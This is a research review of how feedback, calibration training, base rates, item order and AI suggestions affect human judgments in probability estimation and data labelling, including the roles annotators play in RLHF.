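Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people complete 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each. For each general knowledge question, participants chose one of two answers and stated how likely it was to be right. According to Stone and Opel, each participant received a calibration curve and several scores, including the Brier score, after each session and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Participants learned a good deal, almost all of it after the first feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

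*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, a follow-up study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), mentions that the participants never found out which answers were correct. So the training can't have worked by teaching them facts. Their improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

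*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback. Participants forecast 55 American college football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to state probabilities that were too high. Both changes occurred in a single step between the second and third sessions. Feedback on resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination, had little more effect than outcome feedback.

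Participants who received performance feedback also switched from probabilities such as 0.73 to rounder ones such as 0.7, and those with calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different values. They used the probability scale differently but were no better at predicting football. Every group in this experiment received some kind of feedback, so it can't show what practice alone would have done, as Niu and Harvey (2022) point out in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*.

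Stone and Opel included a group without feedback. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how an earlier group had done. The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes. One group received calibration feedback, in which each student saw their own calibration curve and got a few minutes of personal advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group received environmental feedback, a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the periods. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

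| Group and slides | Correct answers, before and after | Overconfidence in points, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56%, 58% | 18.8, 10.6 | 0.293, 0.259 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73%, 75% | 4.2, −2.2 | 0.187, 0.176 |
| Art lecture, hard | 57%, 71% | 17.6, 18.4 | 0.287, 0.233 |
| Art lecture, easy | 74%, 81% | 4.1, 11.2 | 0.177, 0.152 |
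| Neither, hard | 58%, 60% | 18.8, 16.8 | 0.286, 0.273 |
| Neither, easy | 75%, 79% | 4.9, 2.3 | 0.175, 0.153 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but left knowledge roughly unchanged. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides but made people more overconfident on the easy ones. Based on the table, it raised average confidence by about 15 points and accuracy by 14 on the hard slides. On the easy slides, it raised confidence by about 14 points but accuracy by only 7.

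Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training, but their results are less favourable to calibration feedback than this suggests. On the easy slides, the feedback made people slightly underconfident. It also did not reduce overall calibration error significantly more than the unrelated task did. On the hard slides, only the lecture improved the Brier score significantly more than no training. On this evidence, an organiser with half an hour for each participant would have done better to spend it teaching the subject.

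### Half a million letter grids

Outcome feedback is much cheaper than personal coaching, and any labelling platform can provide it. For a long time it was unclear whether feedback improves perception, partly because most of the relevant experiments had 6 to 36 participants, split into two or more groups. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports a much larger test on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

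In Haddara and Rahnev's one-day experiment, 443 people looked at grids of 49 letters, seeing each grid for half a second, and decided whether it held more Xs or more Os. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of the participants saw "correct" or "wrong" after each grid, and the others saw a neutral symbol for the same length of time. After 330 of these grids, everyone judged 150 grids of red and blue circles without feedback, to test whether any benefit carried over.

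Feedback had no effect on sensitivity. D-prime was 1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without it, and the data were about nine times more likely if feedback had no effect than if it had one. Both groups became more accurate with practice, at about the same rate. Feedback also did not make people better at sensing which of their own answers were wrong.

Feedback did reduce bias. Some people lean towards X and others towards O, so the average criterion is close to zero in any large group. Haddara and Rahnev therefore compared how widely the criteria were spread. The standard deviation was 0.21 with feedback and 0.25 without, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). The effect appeared within the first 30 grids. Presumably, participants who often chose X saw that their X answers were wrong more often than their O answers, and adjusted.

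Feedback reduced bias only slightly. The average distance of the criterion from zero was 0.165 with feedback and 0.194 without. At a d-prime of 1.8, people would choose the favoured letter on about 54% of grids with feedback instead of 55%, and their accuracy would rise by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

Feedback had a clearer effect on confidence. Without feedback, people who were better at the task were no more confident than people who were worse at it (the correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.006). With feedback, the correlation was 0.27. Haddara and Rahnev describe this as better confidence calibration, but that term usually implies more than this finding shows, because a whole group could be badly overconfident and still have the same correlation. Their four-point scale also has no percentages attached, so there is no way to tell whether a rating of 3 was too high.

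These gains did not carry over to the coloured circles, but faster decisions did. People with feedback decided about 90 milliseconds faster on the letters and about 50 milliseconds faster on the circles, where they received no feedback.

Judging 330 grids may be too little practice to improve perception. In a second experiment, people judged 500 grids a day for seven days and earned a cent for every three correct answers. Of the 75 who finished, 60 met Haddara and Rahnev's preregistered quality criteria. Sensitivity rose over the week in both groups and, if anything, ended slightly lower in the group with feedback. This experiment was too small to measure changes in bias, so the evidence for those changes comes from the single-day experiment.

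Everyone already knows an X from an O. The letter task is hard because people have to take in 49 letters in half a second, and being told "wrong" doesn't help them do that. A novice who has seen eight practice images of blood cells may not know what a blast looks like, so each corrected answer also teaches them about the task, which makes their situation closer to the art lecture than to the letter grids. Haddara and Rahnev limit their conclusion to simple perceptual tasks. It probably holds for labelling jobs where participants understand the categories from the start, but it shouldn't discourage an organiser from showing correct answers to people who are still learning the categories.

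### Training that only makes people less confident

If feedback mainly affects how people use the confidence scale, automatic calibration feedback should be an inexpensive way to improve probability judgments. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested whether such feedback helps in two experiments with 610 and 871 participants. People chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback. An outcome-feedback group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A performance-feedback group received the same information, plus a score after each question that took their confidence into account, and after each block they were also told their overall over- or underconfidence.

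Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others. These samples are far larger than those of the classic studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lack of improvement.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a much more intensive programme. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback on outcomes and calibration. The course also taught two techniques. In the equivalent bet test, a person imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on the spin of a wheel whose chance of winning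 equals their stated confidence. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In a premortem, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered two sets of 20 questions about city populations. In one set, they judged comparisons true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. In the other, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true population. The analysts were heavily overconfident on the ranges, and training helped a great deal. They started out underconfident on the comparisons, and training made this worse. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, and their confidence fell by more.

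Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' bias went from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, partly because two opposite errors cancelled out. If the course had taught a general skill, analysts who improved more on one task should also have improved more on the other, but they did not. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course shifted people towards lower confidence. This is plausible because the course warned mostly about overconfidence, advised starting with extremely wide ranges, and had people list reasons why they might be wrong. There was no untrained control group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have pushed analysts further from the truth on the comparisons while improving their ranges so much.

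Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had seen something similar in their 1980 follow-up study. They gave 500 questions to 12 untrained people, 15 of the people they had trained between three months and a year earlier, and eight experts on probability judgment, including themselves. The untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 points on average, while the trained group was underconfident by 2.9 points. All eight experts were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average, and their calibration error was about as large as the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected.

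### Why the results differ

The amount of feedback matters little. The gain came after the first of 11 sessions in one classic study and in one step in another, and the change in bias on the letter grids took at most 30 trials. Niu and Harvey tested the question directly by showing people recruited through Prolific ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country. Participants forecast the next year's inflation and stated how likely their forecast was to be within 20% of the true value. After ten countries, feedback stopped and they forecast ten more. In the larger experiment, which analyzed 388 people, different groups had learned the outcomes after every country, every second country, every fifth country, or never. Feedback reduced overconfidence and the tendency to forecast too high, but more frequent feedback was no better. The benefit remained after feedback stopped, so people had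 learned something and weren't just trying harder because someone was checking.

In the smaller experiment, with 87 people in the analysis, frequent feedback cut the average overestimate during the first ten countries from 0.39 to 0.20 percentage points. Over the whole experiment it also made forecasts more erratic, and the two effects cancelled out, so the average absolute error was 0.88 points in both groups. An organiser who measured only bias would have missed the extra noise. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing each outcome made inflation look more volatile, and that people then imitated the volatility in their forecasts. The noise also increased in the larger experiment when people saw the plain outcome after every country.

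Reviewing older work, Niu and Harvey observe that outcome feedback tends to reduce biased confidence when the questions are related, such as a series about city sizes, but not when each is about something different. This makes sense, since someone who learns that they overestimate their knowledge of cities can apply the lesson to the next question. Items in a labelling task are nearly always related, so outcome feedback would seem to suit labelling. But Martin and Mandel's questions were all about city populations and feedback had no effect, so related questions may be necessary for outcome feedback to work but aren't enough.

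The scoring display may also have contributed to the failure. Martin and Mandel used the Practical scoring rule, a modification of the logarithmic rule. The plain logarithmic rule scores a person by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true. Someone who says 90% scores −0.11 if right and −2.30 if wrong, while someone who says 50% always scores −0.69. A negative score for a good answer is discouraging. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues that training scores must suit the psychology of the people who see them as well as have the right mathematical properties, and that standard rules often give forecasters unintuitive feedback. A confusing display can't fully explain the failure, though, because the group that received only outcome feedback never saw the score and didn't improve either.

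In the successful studies, someone explained the results to the participants. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants discussed theirs with an experimenter. Stone and Opel's experimenter gave each student specific advice and asked them to repeat it. Students told to avoid extreme probabilities will use fewer of them, whether or not they have learned anything from their calibration curve. However, personal explanation isn't essential. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice followed 153 business students who made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of training in the app's more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. They call the study exploratory.

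Starting bias accounts for more of the pattern than the other explanations do. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Training that lowers confidence on all questions will therefore look successful on hard ones and harmful on easy ones, as happened with the analysts and, to a lesser extent, Stone and Opel's students.

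Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured how much people adjust their confidence to difficulty by dividing the change in average confidence between hard and easy questions by the change in accuracy. A person who adjusts fully scores 1. Untrained people scored 0.37, trained people 0.30 and experts 0.60, so training had not improved people's ability to recognise a hard question. The trained group was the best calibrated of the three on the 500 questions, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this may have been luck, because the test happened to be about as difficult as the training. Niu and Harvey found the same thing with inflation. Feedback lowered overconfidence about equally for easy and difficult countries, so the difference between them stayed as large as before.

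Starting bias may also explain Martin and Mandel's result, but this is less certain. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on very similar city comparisons, and if Martin and Mandel's participants were too, the feedback had no overconfidence to remove. But the analysts knew more than most people. An earlier group got only about 69% of the comparisons the analysts answered right, and we would normally expect some overconfidence at that accuracy.

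An organiser can use a recalibration curve to produce a uniform shift in confidence afterwards. The curve needs only the gold questions, and it can correct underconfidence as easily as overconfidence without changing how participants judge. Calibration feedback is therefore worth using only if it improves on the curve, and in experiments so far it has mostly produced the same shift less predictably. The case for outcome feedback is stronger where it teaches people what the categories look like. None of these experiments came close to the years of feedback that chess players and regular forecasters receive. How feedback moves the criterion when positive cases are rare is a separate problem.

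### Feedback on questions with no right answer

With preference data, an organiser can still tell annotators that they chose differently from the designers or from most other annotators. Whether this counts as teaching depends on what the organiser wants from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts chatbots using preference data.

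An annotator who acts as an extension of the designers judges replies as the designers would if they had the time. The designers' answer is then correct by definition, so telling the annotator "we would have chosen B" teaches them the task, just as a corrected cell image does.

An annotator used as a source of evidence reports on something the designers don't fully know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Feedback on the dose is useful if it comes from a reliable source, but feedback on the joke is useful only if someone has asked the community. If the designers grade answers by their own opinions, they will get those opinions back and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

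As an authority, an annotator helps to decide how the system should behave. Coyne compares a group of annotators in this role to a small legislature. Its members have a say because they represent the public, whether or not they are good at finding a correct answer. Feedback from the designers on the substance of their choices is never appropriate here, because it would defeat the purpose of asking them. The role also requires a random or representative sample of the population and, most likely, the company's consent to abide by the result. Few annotation projects have either.

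InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences and described in 2022, is the historical example of the extension role. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. According to Coyne, they compared applicants' rankings of replies with their own, and agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. Once work began, they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. These choices make sense for a company that wants its own standards applied consistently, but they would be a poor way to find out what the public prefers. Coyne warns against describing a model trained this way as if it reflected independent human judgment, because that makes the company look less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is.

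Selection and feedback both increase agreement with the designers. A company that rejects people who disagree ends up with a narrower group, but its members still give their own opinions. Feedback changes the answers people give, and the organiser can't recover the original answers afterwards.

This could mislead a developer. Suppose that the designers and 70% of annotators prefer the more detailed of two replies. The designers tell the other 30% that they chose wrongly, and half of those people start picking the detailed reply in similar pairs, possibly without changing their minds about which reply is better. The recorded share choosing the detailed reply rises to 85%. Two randomly chosen annotators now agree about 75% of the time, up from 58%, which would count as an improvement in a quality check. In the usual preference formula, the difference between the two replies' scores doubles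 from 0.85 to 1.73, so the reward model learns to favour detail twice as strongly.

None of the training experiments used preference questions, so how strongly real annotators would respond to feedback is unknown. But in one experiment bias shifted within 30 grids, and in another the effects of feedback lasted after the feedback stopped. If people adjust as quickly to comments on their preferences, a short training round could affect everything they submit afterwards.

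There is still a good argument for feedback, because it would show annotators which question the designers meant. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a person could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own values or those of the community. If annotators interpret it differently, the data mix answers to several questions, and disagreement between annotators no longer shows that they have different preferences. A clearer question, such as "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", would also show what the designers meant, and it would do so before anyone answers and without marking an opinion as a mistake.

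Anthropic's early work shows how hard it is to keep the roles apart. In a 2022 project, its researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. But they also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the channel diluted the annotators' judgments with the researchers' own, but accepts that it may have been necessary in practice. People doing unfamiliar work for weeks will have questions, and refusing to answer them has drawbacks too.

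When annotators need information that might influence them, the organiser can at least collect a judgment before showing it to them. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) did this for *DIALFORK*, a collection of chatbot conversations, most of which depart from a set procedure at a chosen point. Thirty annotators rated how well each conversation followed the procedure before they learned how it had been made. For three of the four types of departure, average ratings ranged from 14 out of 100 when the chatbot went wrong at the start to 58 when it went wrong late, while intact conversations averaged 94. After rating a conversation, the annotators saw the instruction that had supposedly caused the problem and said whether the chatbot had followed it. This order kept the explanation from influencing the ratings of that conversation, but it can't do so for the next one, because by then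 the annotator has some idea of what to look for.

Coyne mainly recommends asking annotators about separate qualities, each with the role that suits it, instead of asking for one overall verdict. An organiser could then correct annotators who miss a wrong dose, explain the company's preferred tone to those who misjudge it, and leave answers about offensiveness alone. This would cost more because each reply would need more questions. But when annotators only choose between A and B, the organiser can't correct a factual mistake without also seeming to correct the taste that went into the same choice.

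## Experiments on how earlier items and AI outputs change later judgments

Participants also learn from the items they judge. Someone who has judged several hundred cells and found few blasts will expect the next cell to be normal, and that expectation can change their answer when the image is unclear. The organiser decides how common positive cases are, what order the items appear in, and whether an AI system's answer is shown beside each one.

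### The prevalence effect

People miss positive cases more often when those cases are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people become worse at recognising rare targets or less willing to report them. On average, people's criteria for reporting a target were 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

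To see what a shift in criterion does, suppose a participant with a sensitivity of 1.5 judges 80 pictures of skin. Some show melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and the rest show harmless moles.

| Images | Criterion | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 melanomas, 40 moles | 0 | 9.1 (23%) | 9.1 (23%) | 18 |
| 16 melanomas, 64 moles | 0 | 3.6 (23%) | 14.5 (23%) | 18 |
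| 16 melanomas, 64 moles | +0.5 | 6.4 (40%) | 6.8 (11%) | 13 |

In the second row the participant behaves as before, but false alarms now outnumber misses by four to one. If the organiser marks each answer, most of the answers marked wrong will be "yes". Requiring more evidence before saying "yes" balances the two kinds of error and avoids five mistakes. Someone paid for accuracy should require even more, because a criterion of about 0.9 gives the fewest errors, around 12, though it misses 57% of the melanomas. Requiring more evidence is therefore sensible for the participant, but it works against an organiser who wants to train a classifier to find cancer.

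### How one block of images affects the next

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) tested whether people carry such a shift into later work. Over six days, 803 users of the DiagnosUs app judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a mole. Each day the app offered four contests of 80 images. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of the images, and participants got feedback either after every image or not at all. The app assigned the contests at random and didn't tell participants the prevalence. People could enter as many contests as they liked, so some completed one and others all 24. Medical students were the largest group, and most participants said they had joined to improve their skills.

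With feedback, people were much stricter at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without feedback, they were slightly less strict at 20%, but the difference in average criterion (0.34 versus 0.31) was not statistically significant.

To measure carry-over, Wolfe took 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks in which the participant had done clearly better than guessing both times, and compared the criterion in each second block with the average for blocks of that type. Participants were less willing than usual to say "melanoma" after a block with 20% melanomas and feedback, and more willing after one with 50% melanomas and feedback. These shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and sensitivity hardly changed. Medical students recognised melanomas better than the other groups but showed the same carry-over.

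Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next block, apart from one borderline result among many tests. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) suggest a reason in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "no" can't tell whether positive cases are rare or being missed. If the app confirms most of those answers, the person learns that positive cases are rare and can use that knowledge next time.

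The delay between blocks made no consistent difference. About half the pairs were at most 15 minutes apart, but the pattern also appeared, somewhat more weakly, in the 40% of pairs separated by more than two hours. The shift was just as large in the second half of the second block as in the first half. Earlier work had suggested that people base their criterion on the last two or three dozen items, which would have weakened the shift after 40 images. Wolfe concludes that the first block works more like education than like a passing adaptation of the eye.

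The evidence that the effects persist is stronger for hours than for days, because only 16% of pairs of blocks were a day or more apart. Participants also chose when to return, and those who came back after a day may differ from those who continued immediately. When Wolfe kept only each person's first pair, the effects were in the same direction, but some were no longer statistically reliable. Still, an organiser who trains people on one mix of cases and then has them label without feedback should expect the training mix to influence the labels.

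### When a rare category grows wider

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2018. They showed people dots one at a time, ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue. People also saw more threat in neutral faces when threatening ones became rare, and judged more of the borderline research proposals unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people's criterion became laxer at low prevalence, whereas the ordinary prevalence effect makes it stricter.

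The effect also occurs with text. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked students whether each of 240 short statements described part of a mental illness. An earlier survey of 1,031 people in Germany had sorted the statements by whether most people considered them clear cases, ambiguous ("A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw") or healthy. Clear cases made up a third of the statements throughout for 71 students, while for 67 others their share fell in steps from a third to about 4%. By the end, the second group was more willing to call a statement a sign of illness. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it should be repeated with more participants.

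None of these people received feedback, which led Lyu and other colleagues to propose in 2021 that feedback determines which effect appears. People who get feedback learn that targets are rare and become stricter, while people who don't get it notice how seldom they say "yes", suspect that they are missing targets and become laxer.

### Blood cells and fake identity cards

The 2025 blood-cell study tested this proposal with 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. Everyone judged a set of 360 cells with feedback and a set of 360 without, and the order of the two sets was random. In each set, half of the first 120 cells were blasts. The share then fell to 20% without warning.

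| Situation | Novices' criterion, at 50% and then 20% blasts | Professionals' criterion, at 50% and then 20% blasts |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | −0.04, 0.55 | 0.01, 0.27 |
| Without feedback, as the first task | 0.04, −0.09 | 0.37, 0.31 |
| Without feedback, after the feedback task | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.55, 0.51 |

(The values with feedback follow from the coefficients of Lyu and colleagues' statistical model, and the others are group averages.)

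Feedback made both groups stricter when blasts became rare, though professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. The small shifts were in the direction that concept change predicts, but they could easily be due to chance.

The last row shows how much carry-over can increase misses. Novices who had just finished the feedback task, which ended with 240 cells at 20% prevalence, kept their strict criterion when half the cells were blasts again. Their criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 of these cells and 0.91 over the last 60. With the novices' sensitivity of roughly 0.8, a criterion of 0.89 implies that they missed about 69% of blasts, compared with about 36% for novices who started without feedback.

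Professionals were strict from the start, perhaps because blasts are rare in their daily work. But novices had first practised with feedback on an even mix of cells until they got 16 of the last 20 right, while professionals started without practice. Wolfe's results suggest that this practice could have set the novices' criterion near zero.

In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) studied the same question with identity checks. In three experiments, the largest with 1,462 participants, people compared a face with the photograph on an identity card. An impostor presented the card in 10%, 50% or 90% of 100 trials. Participants accepted a larger share of impostors when impostors were rare, and rejected a larger share of genuine holders when genuine holders were rare. Feedback made the shift larger, as it had in the fake-card experiments in *You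 shall not pass* (2020). Police officers, border guards and bouncers were as susceptible as everyone else.

In all three experiments, sensitivity was also lower when impostors were rare than when the mix was even. This differs from the average result across the search studies. If sensitivity also drops in a labelling task, choosing a different cut-off afterwards won't fully correct for the effects of low prevalence.

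The proposal is therefore right that feedback reliably strengthens the prevalence effect, which Caruso and colleagues also found across their collection of studies. But removing feedback only weakens or eliminates the effect and doesn't reliably reverse it. Lyu and colleagues describe three face-matching studies without feedback. One found a laxer criterion, another found a small shift in the same direction, and the third found no significant change.

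Knowledge of prevalence probably affects people's judgments more than feedback itself does. In another blood-cell experiment, by Trueblood and others in 2021, the researchers told novices and professionals before each block how common blasts would be, and both groups became stricter without any feedback. An instruction such as "most of these will be normal" could have the same effect in a labelling project.

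Concept change seems most likely when people lack both this knowledge and a clear standard, as they do in many judgments of chatbot replies. Suppose a developer asks annotators every month which replies are offensive, while the chatbot steadily improves. If the annotators start to count milder replies as offensive, the recorded rate of offensive replies will fall more slowly than the real one, and the developer will underestimate the improvement. Outcome feedback could not correct this, because there is no answer key.

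### The pull of the previous item

The previous item can also affect a judgment. In serial dependence, an image looks more similar to the one before it than it really is, so a harmless mole may seem more suspicious after a suspicious one. This effect helps keep everyday vision stable, because objects rarely change from one second to the next, but it can cause errors in a shuffled set of medical images, where the previous image is irrelevant to the current one.

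Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, looked for this effect in about 756,000 judgments of skin images by 1,137 users of an app from Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs. They estimated how malignant each image looked from the share of users who had called it malignant, then examined how users' errors depended on how similar the image was to the previous one. As a baseline, they repeated the analysis using the next image instead, which couldn't have influenced the answer.

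After a moderately similar image, the error rate was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than the baseline, and d-prime was up to 0.20 lower. The effect was weak after a very different image. This pattern is evidence of a perceptual effect, because people who merely press the same button twice would do so whatever the images look like. The effect also faded quickly, from a peak of 3.1 points for the image immediately before to 0.6 points for the image four places back. All these figures are maxima, and the average effect over a whole session is smaller.

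The effect occurred even though users learned the correct answer after every image. This feedback may correct a person's general idea of melanoma, but it comes too late to help with the image they just judged and contains no information about the next one.

### Order effects in text annotation

An earlier text may also push the next judgment away from itself, a contrast effect that is the reverse of serial dependence. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had annotators rate texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). In an interview afterwards, one annotator suspected that a run of subjective texts had made the next one seem more objective than it was. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it gives organisers a reason not to assume which way an earlier text will influence the next judgment.

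Questions about the same text can influence one another too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier work in which annotators labeled posts for hate speech and for offensive language. The share of posts given each label depended on which question came first and on whether both appeared on one screen. Survey researchers have known about such effects for decades, which are stronger for questions about opinions than for questions about facts.

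Sometimes annotators should take earlier items into account. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared ratings of the same utterances in random order and in their original sequence. Annotators rated the emotions as more positive on average in the original sequence, whether or not the speaker was under stress. A developer whose system will follow whole conversations probably wants annotators to rate utterances in sequence.

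Standards can also drift without any obvious trigger. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which contrasting phrases in research papers they found annoying. One annotator applied the label to 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the change should have affected all kinds of phrase alike, so comparisons between kinds are more reliable than the overall percentages.

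### When the earlier item is an AI output

Many labelling tools now show an AI system's answer beside the item. If annotators pick up the system's biases and developers then train on their labels, those biases could grow with each round. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first steps of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On new groups, again split evenly, the classifier chose "sad" 65% of the time.

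A classifier can amplify a bias in this way because its best guess is the more common label when the labels are too noisy for it to learn much else. Glickman and Sharot checked this by varying the noise. When they took accurate labels and changed 3% of them to "sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels of which 53% were "sad", it chose "sad" every time. The human labels, which were right 63% of the time, produced a bias between these two. Combining several people's answers to each item should therefore reduce the amplification, although it leaves any bias that those people share.

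A new group of 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their mind. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. In their first answers to each item, the rate rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same item, so they had learned the bias and were applying it themselves.

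Other people's answers had no such effect when participants knew they came from people. The rate was 51.5%, compared with 50.6% beforehand. Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels to test whether the answers or their supposed source mattered. The rate in the last block reached 55.3% when they presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's. Both the stronger bias in the classifier's answers and people's trust in AI seem to have contributed.

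AI answers can also make people's later judgments more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high shifted their estimates upwards by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to their normal performance. Asking annotators whether an AI affected them is therefore a poor way to check for its influence.

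These experiments cover only one round of the loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the newly biased answers. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. Their main tasks showed the stimuli only briefly, so people had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

### Reviewing AI suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task that people could check. They gave 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether the figure was correct. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

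- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the correct figure or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Neither early errors nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. People who had seen three wrong suggestions early on were no better at catching later ones, and those who had seen three correct ones were no more trusting.

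Requiring a correction made participants reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more incorrect figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but this difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' characteristics. People choose an answer less often when it requires extra work, and whether that hurts the data depends on which mistakes matter more to the organiser.

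Differences between the experiments may explain why the null result for early errors seems to conflict with Glickman and Sharot's findings. People can learn much less from three suggestions than from 300. Participants also had to notice the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. Because the table was in view, careful participants could judge each figure afresh. The null result does not rule out a slower drift among annotators who review suggestions for weeks.

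The bonus may have failed because it was small and out of reach for most people. Another likely reason is that some errors were hard to catch without understanding the reporting rules, and people don't gain that understanding just by wanting to do well. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic differences did. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier, and those who viewed AI and automation more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their advantage. Even so, recruiting only AI enthusiasts to check AI output is risky.

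### Random order, breaks and balanced blocks

Giving every participant a different random order is very easy. If several people judge an image after seeing different images before it, the effects of those earlier images partly cancel in the combined label, which wouldn't happen if everyone saw the same shuffled list. But randomising doesn't make any one person's judgments more accurate, as the skin images show, and it can't stop an annotator's standard from drifting over the whole session. It also doesn't address the effects of prevalence, and it works poorly for conversations.

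Breaks should reduce serial dependence, which had mostly faded after four images. Inserting an unrelated item or two might also reduce it, though none of these experiments tried that. A break is much less likely to reset a criterion that someone has learned from feedback, because Wolfe found that such criteria carried over between blocks more than two hours apart. A break may even change someone's judgments, since the annotator who found more phrases annoying in the second batch was consistent within each day.

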